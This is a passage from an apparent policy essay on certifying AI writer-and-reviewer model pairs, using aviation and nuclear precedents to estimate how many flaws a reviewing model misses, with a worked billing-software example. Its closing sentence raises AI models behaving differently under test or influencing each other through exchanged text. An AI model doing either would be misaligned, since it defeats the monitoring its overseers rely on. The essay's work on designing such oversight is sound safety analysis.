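- Applicants who duplicate a function to improve reliability should make sure that they get the improvement, for example by checking that items meant to be independent have "uncorrelated errors".

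The paper lets applicants assign different levels to different constituents of one system. On a literal reading, two independent constituents at level C could therefore protect against a hazardous failure, using the combinations in ARP4754A. They could not protect against a catastrophic failure, which needs one channel at level A or two at level B, but one of them could back up a conventional program at level A. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, read the limits more strictly in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They say an applicant gets no credit merely because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system.

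The advice about uncorrelated errors concerns the finished items, whereas certifiers of dissimilar software usually examine mainly how developers produced the versions. This makes the advice close to a test of failure independence, but EASA does not specify a method, a sample size or an acceptable correlation. If an assessor applied it literally to language models, most pairs would probably fail, because even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

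When a safety assessment is quantitative, EASA also expects test results for a machine learning model to provide a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, with a margin for the difference between performance in training and on new data. It does not expect this for conventional software, where engineers don't normally estimate how often design errors will cause failures. EASA acknowledges that it is difficult to connect such estimates to safety analysis. But a certifier who accepts a measured failure rate for one model could reasonably accept a measured joint failure rate for two.

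Lower assurance levels may not be a useful form of credit for neural networks, because much of the work they save comes from less demanding test coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage is easy to achieve and reveals little.

The FAA, by contrast, works out requirements case by case. Its first example was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it because the pilot makes the decision and the function needs only level D. Adding a diverse second model could hardly reduce the requirements at that level, so the case sets no precedent for crediting one.

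Much of the European framework is unfinished:

- EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic) and more autonomous applications.
- EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each field of aviation, according to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.
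- EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, is developing ED-324 with the US-based standards body SAE. It covers how to develop and certify aviation products that contain AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

### Rejecting pairs with a shared origin

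The simplest use of a checklist is to disqualify pairs of models that share certain features. NRC staff similarly consider redundant digital systems potentially vulnerable if they have identical requirements or designs, identical software, or unidentified dependencies and interactions.

For two AI models, an assessor could ask whether:

- both started from the same base model
- one learned from the other's answers
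- one company adapted or renamed the other's product

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the certifier would treat the two models as one and give no credit for the second. If every answer is no, the certifier would still give no credit, but the pair could go on to testing.

This avoids the main fault of the NRC's scoring method, which adds points for every difference. A known shared origin is strong evidence that two models will make the same mistakes, while separate origins are only weak evidence that they won't.

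The assessor depends on what developers disclose, so might accept a pair like the nearly identical Google and Writer models. Shared training data is also hard to assess with a yes-or-no question. Most large language models learn from public web text, so a rule against any overlap would reject nearly every pair, and a rule against only complete overlap would reject almost none. A list limited to direct ancestry would be easier to apply, but would miss models that learned the same mistake from the same websites.

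### Measuring what the second model misses

An assessor can look for these hidden connections by testing the two models together. The most useful figure is the fraction of the first model's mistakes that the second fails to catch. Like a beta factor, it is a fraction of one channel's failures, so an assessor can multiply it by the first model's error rate to get the rate of mistakes that both models miss. The closest industrial precedent is the Norwegian oil and gas study, though that study examined equipment already in service.

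The fraction of the writing model's flaws that a reviewing model misses is much easier to measure than a very low rate of joint failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer misses no more than 10 per cent, an assessor needs to see it catch 29 flaws without missing any. To show that it misses no more than 1 per cent, the assessor needs to see it catch 299 without missing any. If the writer makes a serious flaw in one program in 50, about 15,000 programs will contain 300 of them.

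The method becomes less practical as models improve. If the writer made a serious mistake in only one program in 10,000, the assessor would need about three million programs to find 300 flaws. Testers could plant flaws instead, but these may be easier for the reviewer to catch than the writer's own mistakes. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is meant to reveal this difference.

A more serious problem is that the answer key may leave out mistakes. Suppose the writer makes 100 serious mistakes and the reviewer reports 80. Engineers confirm all 80 but find only half of the 20 that the reviewer missed. The measured miss rate is then 10 in 90, or 11 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent. The mistakes that matter most are those that look right to both models, and the test is least reliable for these because they may look right to people too.

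The assessor also has to record how often the reviewer rejects good programs, because a reviewer that rejected every program would never miss a faulty one. The reviewer should check each program more than once, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Tieman and Markou likewise had their models answer each benchmark question more than once.

### Capping the credit

A certifier can allow for flaws in the test by capping the credit it gives, however good the results, as British nuclear regulators and IEC 61508 do. For AI, a certifier might credit a second model that reviews the first with reducing undetected mistakes by a factor of five at most. A reviewer that missed 4 per cent of the flaws in its test would then get the same credit as one that missed 20 per cent.

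Limiting the improvement credited to the second model is not enough, because the claim still gets stronger whenever the first model improves. With a factor of five, a writer that makes a serious mistake in one program in 1,000 would support a claim of one in 5,000, and a writer ten times better would support one in 50,000. But the second model may add less and less if the two increasingly fail on the same hard problems. A limit on the claim itself, such as one undetected mistake in 1,000 programs, would stop the claim from strengthening indefinitely, and it is closer to the British limit on claims for a single system.

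Both limits are matters of judgement, because nobody has the operating records needed to choose between a factor of five and a factor of 20. A cap also gives developers little reason to look for a more independent pair of models once they have reached it. And if the reviewer misses half of the writer's mistakes but the test shows it missing only 10 per cent, even a factor of five is too generous.

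### Using a different kind of checker

The checker could be an ordinary program instead of a second model. Aviation accepts this when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, and EASA appears willing to extend the principle to AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper does not define "independently" or discuss whether a second AI model could do the checking.

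A small proof checker has the strongest case for meeting this condition, for the reasons the Kind 2 study showed. Compilers that enforce strict memory rules, and tests that engineers write from the requirements, offer some of the same protection. The assessor would examine the checker and the specification instead of comparing two models. The models' training data and ancestry would matter little unless a model had also written the specification or the tests.

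The "fully" requirement is hard to meet, as Pothon found even for conventional code generators. A proof can show that a program never pays the same invoice twice if someone has specified that requirement, but not that the program does everything its users want. The credit should therefore apply only to the kinds of mistake the checker covers, and the developer needs another defence against the rest.

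### Assuming that both models fail

A certifier can also give no credit for diversity and ask what would happen if both models made the same mistake, as the NRC does for identical computers in a reactor.

If one model writes software and another reviews it, the assessor would assume that the first writes the most harmful program it credibly could and that the second approves it. The possible damage then depends on what the program can access. A program that can only read a copy of some data can do much less damage than one that can delete the original. The assessor would credit other protections, such as backups and gradual releases, only if neither model controls them, so a monitoring program that the first model wrote would not count.

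This method needs no correlation figures, so it avoids most of the difficulties of measuring them. But a reactor's safety analysis covers a short list of events, while a general-purpose model may do thousands of kinds of work. The assessor can deal with this only by restricting what the models may change. Any restriction would rule out some useful work, and for that work the method can identify a problem but not solve it.

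### One claim that uses all five

The measures are more useful together, because each covers some of the others' weaknesses. Suppose a company wants one AI model to write 10,000 changes a year to its billing software and another to review them. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

The assessor first checks the models' origins. The developers state that the models were built from different base models and that neither was trained on the other's answers. If the assessor knew this was false, the reviewer would get no credit for independence.

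In a trial, the writer makes 15,000 changes to a copy of the software. Engineers examine every change at half an hour each, which takes 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one engineer's time. They find serious flaws in 300 changes, or 2 per cent. Half of the flaws break a rule in a formal specification that the engineers wrote, such as "no customer can see another customer's bill". An automatic checker tests every change against these rules. The engineers assume that mistakes in the rules will let 5 per cent of such flaws through, and they give the reviewer no credit for catching these flaws.

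The reviewer then examines the other 150 flawed changes and misses 12, or 8 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as about 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The certifier caps the credit at a factor of five, so the calculation uses 20 per cent. For simplicity, it treats the writer's error rate as exact.

| Kind of flaw | Changes with the flaw | Share that gets through | Changes with an undetected flaw |
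|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule in the specification | 1% | 5% (assumed) | 0.05% |
| Any other serious flaw | 1% | 20% (capped) | 0.20% |
| Total | 2% | | 0.25% |

The company can therefore claim that at most about 25 changes a year, or one in 400, will have an undetected serious flaw. Without either check, there would be 200 a year.

A less careful assessor could easily have claimed more credit. Suppose the reviewer missed only 2 per cent of the flaws that testers had planted. Using that figure for the second row would give 0.02 per cent and reduce the total from 25 undetected flaws a year to 7. If the assessor had instead discovered that the models shared a base model, the second row would stay at 1 per cent and the total would rise to 105.

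The assessor now assumes that a flawed change gets through. The company releases each change to 1 per cent of its customers for a day, and a conventional program, which neither model can alter, compares the bills with payment records. The new software can't delete records or move money. The worst credible result is that 1 per cent of customers receive wrong bills for a day, and the company can correct them. The company and the certifier would have to decide whether 25 such events a year are acceptable.

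Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 changes affect the release process, the access permissions or the comparison program. A flaw in one of them could disable the protections that limit the damage. At a rate of one undetected flaw per 400 changes, the company would expect one in this group every two years, with no clear limit on the harm. The assessor therefore excludes these changes, and engineers have to write or fully review them.

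The resulting claim is that at most one in 400 changes to the billing software outside the protected parts will have an undetected serious flaw, and that such a flaw will affect at most 1 per cent of customers for a day. The claim covers only these changes and the tested versions of the two models.

Most of the safety in this example comes from the restrictions and the gradual release. The reviewer still removes at least four-fifths of the flaws the automatic checker can't find, if the cap is conservative enough. The trial supports that but can't prove it, because the engineers may have missed some of the same flaws as the reviewer.

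### Harder work and newer models

The trial result may not apply to different work. Suppose the reviewer misses 5 per cent of flaws in routine changes and 50 per cent in difficult ones. If a tenth of the flaws in the trial are in difficult changes, the overall miss rate is 9.5 per cent. If the company later gives the models more ambitious work and half of the flaws are in difficult changes, the rate rises to 27.5 per cent, above the rate assumed in the cap, even though neither model has changed.

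Tieman and Markou's results offer only limited reassurance about new tasks. The correlation between compression distance and shared mistakes was strongest on two very difficult benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.45) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.34). This is some evidence that a useful kind of difference between models carries over to harder questions. But the correlation only helps rank pairs of models, and an assessor needs to know how many mistakes a particular pair will share.

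A certifier could measure the miss rate separately for routine and difficult work and limit the credit to the categories tested. EASA's concept paper similarly asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, detect inputs outside those conditions and provide a safe response. EASA notes that detection is much harder for complex inputs such as images and language than for simple sensor readings. A company could use rough signs of unfamiliar work, such as the size of a change or the parts of the software it affects, but some difficult changes would look routine.

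Updates cause a different problem, because evidence that one version of a model is independent of another model is little evidence that the next version will be. The FAA plans to begin with models that don't change once they are in use, which suits a small network in an aircraft better than a commercial language model. A company could ask its suppliers to keep the tested versions available, but it would then miss improvements and corrections.

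Renewing the credit takes more work when the writer is updated than when only the reviewer is. For a new reviewer, the assessor can reuse the 150 flawed changes from the trial, provided that nobody used them to train it. A new writer may make different mistakes, so the engineers need to collect a new set of flaws. A company might therefore update its reviewer more often than its writer.

Records from normal use can show whether the credit should lapse sooner. EASA asks applicants to choose measures, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold. The billing company's claim allows an average of about two undetected flaws a month. If the claim were true, seven or more would occur in fewer than one month in 100, so the company could suspend the credit if it found seven from the same month. A low count would be weaker evidence for the claim, because some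 flaws stay hidden for months.

Unlike reactor channels, AI models might also behave differently during tests or influence each other through the text they exchange, so a trial could overstate how well one model checks another.
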